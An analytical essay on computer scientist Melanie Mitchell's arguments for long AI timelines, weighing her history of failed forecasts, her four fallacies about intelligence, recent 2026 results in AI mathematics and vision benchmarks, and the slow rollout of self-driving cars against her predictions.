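# Melanie Mitchell on AI timelines, hype cycles and self-driving cars

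## Failed forecasts since 1958 and Mitchell's own prediction

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, an interdisciplinary research centre in New Mexico. Since at least 2018 she has argued that people, including AI researchers, keep underestimating how long human-level AI will take. Human-level AI means a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental abilities. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for much the same idea, though they disagree about its definition. Forecasts of when such a machine will arrive are called timelines. Mitchell bases her case against short timelines on the field's history of booms and collapses, what she sees as mistaken assumptions about intelligence, and the slow arrival of self-driving cars.

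Mitchell came to AI through Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and took her doctorate under him. Her thesis project was Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters (if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?). She graduated in 1990, a bad time to look for work in AI. In a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, she recalled being advised, when she left graduate school, to keep "artificial intelligence" off her CV and use a euphemism.

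Her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, grew out of a 2014 meeting at Google. Hofstadter told the engineers there that AI terrified him because shallow tricks might reproduce what he valued most in human minds. The engineers thought human-level AI was getting much closer and were quite relaxed about it. Mitchell told the physicist Sean Carroll in the Mindscape episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense* that she shared neither the fear nor the confidence. She set out to learn what state the field was really in.

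### Springs and winters

Mitchell gave the fullest version of her history in a later paper. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a field that alternates between AI springs and AI winters. In a spring, researchers make optimistic predictions and governments and companies invest heavily. In the winter that follows, progress has stalled, people have lost confidence, and funding and jobs become scarce.

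Mitchell's list of failed forecasts starts in 1958, when the New York Times reported on the perceptron, a simple learning machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The US Navy, which was demonstrating it, expected it to grow into a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1980. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that he expected something not far from the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years, or by 1976 at the latest. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, took a generation to be about 30 years, which puts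 Minsky's deadline at 1997.

The first AI winter had a technical cause. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, by a weight and fires if the sum passes a threshold. When it gives a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusts the weights. It has no layer between input and output, so it cannot form intermediate features such as the loop in a 6 or a 9. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* how narrow a range of problems such a device can learn. Adding a "hidden" layer of artificial neurons in the middle would help, but nobody knew how to train one, because it was unclear how much each hidden neuron had contributed to a wrong output. Mitchell told Mindscape that an answer came only in the later 1970s, with the backpropagation algorithm.

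In 1973 the Lighthill report, which the British government had commissioned, and a US Department of Defense study both gave very negative assessments of AI's prospects, and funding fell sharply in both countries.

Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s. Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Japan put huge sums into its Fifth Generation project, the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, and a new group of researchers took up neural networks again. The main problem this time was that expert systems were brittle, meaning that their rules broke down in situations their builders had not planned for. Mitchell traces this to a lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing and that the specialists therefore never thought to write down. The two government programmes ran into similar trouble,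 while the neural networks of the time did well on small examples but did not scale up to complex ones.

Mitchell opens her 2021 paper with a warning from the middle of the 1980s AI boom. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, asked a conference audience to imagine that within five years autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", every startup goes under, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. An AI winter did begin about five years later. But Mitchell's quotation leaves out McDermott's own doubts. In the transcript of the session, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he introduces the scenario as a worst case and then says he does not think it "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it". He was also reporting a worry common among older researchers, though her shortened version reads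 as his own view. The full text arguably supports her argument better, since a well-known critic of AI hype could describe the coming collapse in some detail and still think it improbable. On the same panel Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled telling a colleague ten years earlier that he could do what he had promised within ten years. He had not done it, and he now thought that even fifty years might be too few.

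During the 1990s and 2000s, researchers turned to machine learning, which builds predictive models from data, and many of them avoided the name "AI". Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off around 2010, when huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods made it practical. It succeeded at speech recognition, translation and the game of Go, and people began to talk about human-level AI again.

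In mid-2021, Mitchell saw a new form of the old weakness in deep networks. They often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give right answers on the training data for the wrong reasons, and they can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice. She acknowledged that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would fix the problem, but she thought the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue.

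### Mitchell's own forecasts

Mitchell made her firmest early prediction in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), the reprint of an essay the New York Times ran on 5 November 2018. She picked out two forecasts. Shane Legg, chief scientist of the AI company DeepMind, had said human-level AI would be "passed in the mid-2020s". Mark Zuckerberg had said Facebook aimed to get better than human level at vision, hearing, language and general cognition over the next five to ten years. Having watched similar predictions fail, she wrote, "I'm certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well."

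Both targets were older than a reader of the essay would have guessed. Legg made his statement in 2008, and Mitchell cites a page on a fan-edited wiki for it. Zuckerberg made his, which she called recent, in 2015, so his ten years ended in 2025. He was also describing a company goal, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

She was certain because the systems of 2018 did not understand what they processed. Google Translate mistook a pig's pen for a writing pen. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level failed when someone moved the on-screen paddle slightly. She doubted that deeper networks and larger datasets alone would fix this, and thought the field would probably have to step back from them and return to studying intelligence itself.

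Mitchell is more guarded about time in her 2019 book. *Ten Years Away*, Kassan's review for Skeptic magazine, quotes at length a passage from the last chapter that gives no dates. In it, she says that current AI is far from general intelligence and that superintelligence is not "anywhere on the horizon". Elsewhere in the book, she makes a claim that is much easier to test, that machines are extremely unlikely ever to reach human level in translation and reading comprehension by learning from online data alone.

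Mitchell's best-known numbers come from her conversation with Lex Fridman. He asked how many years remained until human-level or superhuman AI, and conceded that any answer would most likely be wrong. Mitchell called the question unfair and then said "more than 100 years". She added that in her book she had quoted someone who put human-level intelligence "100 Nobel prizes away", a unit she liked because it counts discoveries. Later, when discussing existential risk, she repeated the figure and added, "Maybe even more than 500 years, I don't know."

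With these figures, Mitchell was expressing a belief that the goal is very far off and that several large discoveries stand in the way. They aren't worked estimates. She attached no probability to either, and the second is five times the first within a single conversation. On the same Lex Fridman Podcast episode, she said she would bet that nobody can build intelligence without understanding the human mind to some significant extent. She immediately added that she could be wrong, because brute-force methods, with big data and huge networks, had got much further than she would have expected. She also said she would be willing to call a machine intelligent if it passed a strict, hours-long Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person by conversation. That test might come much sooner, since the inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a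 machine would pass it by 2029.

### From past failures to future ones

The history supports these forecasts less than it seems to. Until human-level AI exists, any forecast of its arrival that has come due must have been too early. An observer in 2019 would have seen the same unbroken run of failures whether human-level AI was ten years away or five hundred. The run does show that confident experts can be wrong by decades, which is a reason to trust all such forecasts less, including "more than 100 years".

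The long wait does carry some information, which a crude calculation can roughly measure. Suppose we know only that the field began in 1956 and had not succeeded by 2019, and that each year carries the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, the standard formula here, puts the probability of at least *m* further years without success after *n* failed ones at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). With *n* = 63, the chance of success reaches 50 per cent after 64 more years, in the 2080s. The chance of waiting more than 100 years is 39 per cent, and of more than 500 years 11 per cent. These figures are not a sound basis for planning, since progress in AI plainly does not depend on a fixed yearly chance. But even someone who considered only the failures would not have reached Mitchell's dates with any confidence.

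People keep quoting bold, wrong predictions for decades, but not cautious ones. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tracked down many of the original texts and concluded that hype did peak between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Shannon, who is on Mitchell's list as an optimist, told a panel that same year, 1961, that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Simon's sentence about machines doing any work a man can do comes from a passage predicting that people would keep many jobs, because machines would have a smaller advantage in them. This context helps Simon only a little, because he was still saying that machines would be technically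 capable of the work.

A survey gives a fairer picture than quotations. In 1972 a researcher polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The largest group expected these systems only after 2022, so their absence before then does not count against its forecast. The other two groups, together a majority, were too early. This supports Mitchell, but less strongly than her list suggests.

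Muehlhauser's reading also weakens the idea of a repeating cycle. The boom of the 1980s seems to have been mostly about selling narrow expert systems, one of which was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. He calls the evidence mixed, and Mitchell notes that the Strategic Computing Initiative did fund work towards general AI. Still, if Muehlhauser is right, the second winter followed a commercial disappointment, and forecasts of human-level AI clearly collapsed only once, not twice as Mitchell's account suggests.

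In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt to count old forecasts. Their database held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave timelines, and they reduced each timeline to a single date. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Only 15 of the 95 had already failed, and these looked much like the rest. They concluded that any AI timeline deserves far more uncertainty, but not that the true date must be later than people think.

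Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from non-experts, rests on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that they apparently mistook a spreadsheet column recording how each person reached a prediction for one recording who was an expert, and both agreed. The groups do differ in Armstrong's corrected breakdown, where 54 per cent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent of those by futurists and 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse and the sample is probably skewed, since Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts in a version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists and one series of interviews.

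Some of the forecasts Mitchell cites have not failed, because their dates have not yet arrived. As examples of renewed optimism, she cites two surveys, from 2016 and 2018, in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find a way to train networks with hidden layers, and Mitchell said on Mindscape that others soon proved them wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day that Muehlhauser judged largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus had few failed deadlines to point to at the time, and argued from what the programs lacked. Mitchell argues the same way, most fully in the four fallacies she describes in her 2021 paper, and her long timelines depend far more on that argument than on the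 list of old predictions.

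## The four fallacies Mitchell blamed for overconfident forecasts in 2021

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* went online on 26 April 2021. The title adapts a remark by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and admitted at the field's fiftieth anniversary that AI was harder than its founders had thought. Mitchell argues that researchers keep underestimating the difficulty because four assumptions about intelligence make human-level AI look nearer than it is. In a podcast interview about the paper (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 036*, 2021), she said she meant the four to explain why people's timelines had always been so optimistic, and agreed with her host that "fallacy" might not be quite the right word. She gives no date of her own for human-level AI in the paper.

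### The monkey in the tree

The first fallacy is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so any advance on a narrow task brings general AI closer. Mitchell cited people who had called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-show program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step, or a first step, towards something much bigger. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

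Someone who believes in the continuum can forecast a date by guessing how much progress is left and dividing it by the rate of the past ten years. The monkey's height above the ground can be measured, and it does increase, but it doesn't show when anyone will reach the moon. Dreyfus and Mitchell have always seen common sense as the obstacle, and a program can keep getting better at chess indefinitely without acquiring any.

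GPT-3 was a poor example to put beside a chess computer, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who answered each fallacy on the Effective Altruism Forum two days after the paper appeared, thought it misguided to deny that a model with this ability was a step towards general intelligence. The LessWrong post *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* makes a similar objection and adds that even game-playing methods generalise a little, since DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which mastered other games as well.

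Later developments have supported these critics. Training on huge collections of text, followed by further tuning, produced systems that converse, translate, write programs and prove theorems, without a separate machine for each task. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed it". Five years earlier she had told the same interviewer that machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they were trained on. When he asked whether this still held, she replied that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer in a system that has trained on everything, at least in a field like mathematics.

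That difficulty is real, but it makes the argument less useful for forecasting. If developers can get around poor transfer by training on most of what people have written, the gap between narrow and general AI may be much easier to cross than the monkey's gap between treetop and moon. The argument still supports a more modest point, that people can't tell from a steadily rising score how far there is to go.

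### Moravec's paradox and the mathematics of 2026

People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Marvin Minsky summarized the field's experience as "easy things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. The parts of the brain that see and move draw on a billion years of experience, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. We don't notice the older parts working, so we don't account for them in our forecasts.

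Mitchell's best example is a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer. Ng said in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. A forecaster who accepts this will think seeing and listening are nearly solved. Once machines also win at Go, which people find very hard, little seems left to solve. In reply, Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that a six-year-old can play charades, even though the game takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

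Ngo agreed that the paradox was important and underrated, but added that it also "cuts the other way": if chess and Go turned out to be easy, mathematics and physics might be too. In 2022 another commenter, Bill Benzon, objected that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, while mathematics and physics are open-ended. The objection was sensible, but it turned out to be wrong about mathematics.

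On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

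Mitchell had discussed such results in July, after an AI solved the unit distance problem, one of many that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. She called the solution creative, but said that people see pure mathematics as the most exalted display of intelligence, "and yet we know that hard things are easier for machines". She wondered whether mathematics would turn out like chess, where Deep Blue's 1997 victory led to little in other fields.

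The autumn results fit the paradox, since machines succeeded at something people find extremely hard. They fit the comparison with Deep Blue less well, because mathematics, as djbinder points out, is cumulative, while a won chess game leaves nothing to build on. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do new things with them, some of practical value.

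Mitchell had also asked how much people had to sort good results from bad. She recalled a program by Douglas Lenat, probably EURISKO, that produced hundreds of mathematical ideas, nearly all junk, and left a human to find the good ones. Software now does much of that checking, and 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete computer-checked proof. She also asked how many wrong approaches a model tries first. That is harder to answer because, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

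### Are easy things still hard?

The other half of the paradox has weakened. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the exam from seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so it concentrates on known weaknesses. Even so, the five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try.

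Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of the same question. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. But visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

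This pattern is roughly what Moravec would have expected, and results from other vision tests partly fit it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes only visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models solved 65.6 per cent of its 2,876 questions, even though one right answer in three tries was enough. But in *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 per cent of questions about which objects are closer or further left, compared with 87.2 per cent for people. Its lead was larger on questions about how many objects lie within a given distance. The people and the models saw different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

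In text, the gap has more or less closed. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, used to claim that ordinary people beat every model on it, but that claim is now crossed out. The human score of 83.7 per cent came from nine participants.

So by late 2026, on tests of this kind, the only things still easy for people and hard for machines were some visual tasks and getting simple things right every time. Mitchell's 2021 list was much longer and included holding a conversation. However, none of these tests covers mobility, which was half of Moravec's example. *Humanity's First Exam* is also a limited test of common sense, with only 16 questions on everyday physical reasoning and eight on cause and effect.

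The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is a fact about intelligence. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) found that nobody had tested it. A proper test would take a representative sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and check for the predicted relationship. Researchers instead concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are the interesting ones. Narayanan argues that ignoring the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both is enough to create the pattern. He still does not favor short timelines, and he regards superhuman AI reasoning as a myth.

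The paradox gives little help in predicting what machines will do next, or when, if a task can move from the hard list to the easy one once machines improve at it. Translation may be an example. In her 2019 book, Mitchell thought machines extremely unlikely ever to translate at a human level by learning from online data alone. Her 2021 paper lists translation between hundreds of languages among the things that proved "relatively easier for machines". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "easier" need not mean human-level. The paper also lists conversation among the hardest things for machines, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released.

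### Names that promise too much

Mitchell takes the phrase "wishful mnemonic" from Drew McDermott, whose description of a possible AI winter opens her paper. In 1976 he complained that researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that the program understands, which still has to be shown. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it understood something.

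Mitchell found that people still described programs this way decades later. An IBM executive said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on AlphaGo described the program as thinking it would win. She thinks even "learning" overstates what machines do. A person who has learned to open one door can open most doors, but getting machine-learning systems to apply what they have learned to new situations is the subject of a whole subfield, called transfer learning.

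Such names affect forecasts most directly through benchmarks. Researchers call a set of a few thousand questions a test of reading comprehension or general language understanding. A program then beats the human score, which typically comes from online crowd workers. Newspapers report that computers read better than people, and a forecaster who believes the headline counts reading as solved.

The program may have learned a shortcut instead of learning to read, because training rewards right answers, whatever produced them. The usual way to detect shortcut learning is to remove the information that the task is supposed to require. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an AI system that was very good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It turned out that the system could answer them without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

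This part of the paper met the least resistance. Ngo called it "true and important" and added his own example. Programs are said to "plan" when they search through trees of possible moves, which is nothing like how people plan with abstractions, and the shared word hides the difference. The LessWrong reviewer agreed that such language misleads the public, but thought specialists could usually understand what it means technically. Someone who works on AlphaGo knows that its "goal" is shorthand for a quantity that training minimises. If that's right, wishful mnemonics explain bad headlines better than researchers' bad forecasts. Mitchell believes the words also shape experts' thinking without their noticing. That seems plausible, but she gives no evidence that this has changed anyone's forecasts.

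This criticism applies much less than usual to the AI results in mathematics from 2026. A shortcut works by exploiting patterns in a set of known answers, and an open problem has no known answer. A proof checker also accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of what people call the program that wrote it. These results are evidence of ability in mathematics, but not in reading or common sense, where the criticism still applies. Mitchell says that models will write a beautiful short story and then often fail in odd ways when she and her colleagues ask them questions about it.

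### Does intelligence need a body?

Most of the hostile mail Mitchell received was about her last fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain. She argues that nearly all AI research has assumed the mind could run without a body. She disputes this with evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely tied to those for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts rest on physical metaphors. She thinks emotions and social life matter too, and may be part of what makes intelligence possible.

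This assumption leads to forecast dates more directly than the others do. A forecaster estimates the brain's computing power, extends the trend in hardware until it reaches that level, and allows some time for the software. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, another deep-learning pioneer, who compared the brain's trillions of connections with the billions in the largest networks of the day. He said the field was a few orders of magnitude short, but he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". She also quotes a philosopher's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. The second quotation is weaker evidence for her case because it contains no date and the philosopher concedes that the right software may be very hard to create.

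Critics told her that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed. She found this argument specious, and it is incomplete, because Hawking grew up with a working body. His case suggests that thinking can continue without movement, but not that it could have developed without it.

Ngo's criticism is harder to answer. He called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". If it means that concepts draw on several senses, then CLIP, a model that connects images with text, already qualifies. If it means that thought is bound up with perception and action, programs that learn by trial and error have both. The LessWrong reviewer tried to quantify the disagreement. If the body performs some of the computation, matching a person might take 2, 10 or even 100 times more computing power than matching the brain alone, which the reviewer thought would make no difference in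 the long run. If available computing power doubled every two years, a factor of 100 would delay human-level AI by about 13 years, which would matter to a forecaster but is much less than a century.

A commenter on the review thought even this gave too much weight to the idea of the body as a computer, and offered a better reason to think the body matters. A child who pushes a block and watches it fall is running a small experiment, and experiments reveal cause and effect much more clearly than observation alone. By this reasoning, a machine would need some way to act on the world, but a robot arm or a good simulation might be enough.

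Mitchell's own view of embodiment has moved, and she was already coming round to the idea in 2019. In March 2021 she gave a talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop, which Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. There she listed five fallacies, with the idea of a "pure" intelligence, free of human biases and goals, as a separate item. Her claim about the body was fairly mild. She said that nothing beyond the brain produces intelligence, but that it is hard to understand a brain apart from its body and surroundings, and that machines are unlikely to extract common sense from data without much interaction with the world. On the podcast later that year she went further and said that human-level AI might not be possible in a disembodied machine.

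By March 2026 she had softened this view. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, reports that she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence needs a body, though certain that having one makes learning more efficient. The difference matters for timelines. If a body is necessary, no amount of text will produce human-level AI. If it only makes learning more efficient, developers can make up for the lack of one with more data and computing power, as they have been doing. The October proofs came from a model with no body, so either mathematics doesn't require bodily experience or the model absorbed enough of it second-hand from human writing.

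### Too early, or only uncertain?

Mitchell uses the fallacies to explain why forecasts of AI progress tend to be too early, and her explanation is fairly convincing for past forecasts. People who took a checkers program for the beginnings of a mind, or thought vision would be simple, did expect too much too soon. It is less clear whether the same reasoning shows that today's forecasts are too early.

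Human-level AI has to do everything that people do, so the last ability to arrive sets the date. Forecasters who overlook the difficulty of that ability will arguably predict too early a date, however well they judge the rest.

But the error can also make a forecast too late. A forecaster in 2021 might have expected machines to master everyday perception by 2030 and research mathematics by 2070, and therefore predicted human-level AI in 2070. If machines instead master the mathematics in 2026 but perception only in 2050, the forecast is twenty years too late. The forecaster has still made the mistake Mitchell describes, by assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines and what is hard for people is hard for machines. AI research is also hard for people. If machines prove good at it, they may help to solve the problems that people find easy, and Moravec's paradox would then be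 a reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

The other fallacies have a similar limit. Rejecting the continuum removes one way of measuring the remaining distance without replacing it. Dropping wishful names lowers an inflated estimate of what machines can do now, but by an unknown amount. The claim about the body would push dates later if it were true, but Mitchell no longer commits to it. She also quotes prominent people to support her account of the fallacies, but doesn't show that people who hold these assumptions give earlier dates than those who don't.

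Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in the same forum thread as Ngo, wanted sceptics such as Mitchell and Marcus to build models and make quantified predictions, because he couldn't tell whether their timelines were longer or shorter than those of people who had. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that Mitchell does mention timelines of more than a century "here and there". She does, but the four fallacies don't support an estimate of 100 years over one of 30.

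## Self-driving cars and rare road situations, 2015 to 2026

Mitchell's other main evidence is the late arrival of self-driving cars. It is easier to check than the four fallacies because the forecasts had dates and the cars can be counted. Mitchell opened her 2021 paper with three of these forecasts. In 2015 The Guardian predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. In 2016 Business Insider predicted that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, promised more than a million cars with full self-driving within a year. Several carmakers had also planned to launch self-driving cars in 2020. None of this happened, and Mitchell opened a lecture in January 2022 with Musk's promise.

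The two forecasts with numbers are still far from true. The largest American operator of robotaxis, taxis with no human driver in the car, is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city, which add up to at least 3,600 cars in September 2026. Business Insider's figure was more than two thousand times larger, and the fleets of Chinese companies such as Baidu are too small to close that gap. Musk had promised about a million cars. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that by 3 September 2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven a total of a million miles without a safety monitor in the car.

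### What counts as self-driving

Some of the confusion comes from the word "self-driving". SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, roads and weather it is designed for. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can go wherever a competent human driver could.

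For years Tesla sold a Level 2 system as Full Self-Driving, a name that would fit well among Mitchell's examples of wishful mnemonics. In her 2021 paper, she complained of attempts to achieve full self-driving by redefining the term. Waymo's cars are Level 4. A company at that level can expand its cars' operating domain gradually, adding a city, then freeways, then snow. Whether its cars can eventually drive anywhere depends largely on how many unusual situations arise on roads.

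### The long tail

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Mitchell accepted that self-driving cars did well in most normal situations in reasonable weather, but she worried that the world is open-ended. Any one odd situation, or edge case, is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that a car will keep encountering them. Engineers call this the long tail. A system trained on recorded driving will have learned from only some of these situations, and it has no common sense to help it handle the rest.

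Her essay for Aeon the same year, reprinted by The Next Web as *Snowmen can't walk* (2021), describes how human drivers respond to unexpected things in the road. They drive over a torn paper bag, swerve around broken glass and stop for a dog, but keep going towards a flock of pigeons because the birds will fly away. They might drive through a heap of snow but steer around a snowman. If a ball bounces into the road, they expect a child to follow. They can do all this without having met the exact situation before. Mitchell doubted that explicit rules or more training data would solve the problem for self-driving cars.

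A car that can't tell which obstacles matter will either hit things it should avoid or brake for things it could ignore. Mitchell had read that self-driving cars often slammed on the brakes, and that their most common accident was being rear-ended by a human driver. In a later column for Science, she described a Tesla that kept stopping at one spot for no apparent reason. Its owner eventually noticed a roadside billboard with a picture of a sheriff holding a stop sign.

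Fridman, who was working on autonomous vehicles, pointed out that a car may brake because it misreads what is in front of it or because its designers programmed it to be extremely cautious. He also noted that many cars relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and used less machine learning than their makers advertised. This is a gap in Mitchell's argument, because a car can avoid hitting an object without knowing what it is. A cautious car can fail to recognize many things and still avoid a crash, though it will make some annoying stops.

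### The moved paddle

Fridman compared the edge cases to an experiment Mitchell had described earlier. DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, it became far better than people. It even learned to tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it. When another group moved the paddle up by a couple of pixels, a system of the same type could no longer play, though a person would hardly notice the change.

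Mitchell concluded that the system had never learned the concepts of a paddle, a ball or a tunnel, and that people had read these into its behaviour. Fridman wondered whether handling a moved paddle was just one more thing for it to learn. She agreed that training with the paddle in different places might fix it, and said the key question was whether the problem was the data or the method. She would bet that in more complicated worlds a machine could not pick out the right concepts from raw data without something innate to start from.

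### How much would more data help?

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, and each kind occurs once in 10 million miles. A car then meets an odd event of some kind every 1,000 miles on average. If the events are independent, the share of kinds that a fleet has seen after *m* miles is 1 − e<sup>−*m*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is the average number of miles between events of one kind. The fleet would see about 10 per cent of the kinds in a million miles and nearly all of them in 100 million.

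If there are instead a million kinds of odd event, each occurring once in a billion miles, the car still meets one every 1,000 miles, so a passenger would notice no difference. But the fleet would encounter only about 10 per cent of the kinds in 100 million miles, and would need about 3 billion miles to encounter 95 per cent.

A self-driving car's safety depends partly on how often it meets a situation that no car in its fleet has seen. After the fleet has driven 100 million miles, this happens about once in 22 million miles if there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and about once in 1,100 miles if there are a million. More data therefore helps only if there are few enough kinds. An operator could get some idea of how many there are by checking how often its rare events repeat.

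Waymo says its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That would be more than enough to cover the shorter tail of rare situations, but only about 24 per cent of the longer one.

The example understates what the cars can do, because it assumes they can handle only kinds of event they have already met, but a mattress and a sofa in the road call for much the same response. Simulation also helps, since engineers can generate thousands of variations on one strange event, though it helps less with events that nobody has recorded or imagined. Mitchell wrote in the Aeon essay that she suspected there was no shortcut to common sense through training videos or virtual environments.

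### Prepared areas

Towards the end of the Fridman interview, Mitchell made four claims about driving, and some have held up better than others. She expected "autonomous" to take on a narrower meaning. People would ride in areas with the necessary sensors and mapping, rather than sleep in the back while the car went anywhere. In those areas, cars could do "just fine" without full common sense, as long as pedestrians didn't mess with them too much.

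This was a good prediction. At the end of October, Waymo had a service in 15 American cities and another 15 on its list (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In February it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. By September it was giving about 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla is much further behind. On 2 November it opened in Fort Worth, its seventh city with no safety monitor in the car (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).

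Mitchell was right about the maps. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's safety data come only from urban roads the company had mapped in advance. But most of the sensors went onto the cars, and cities did not have to rebuild their streets around them. That makes expansion cheaper than she seems to have expected.

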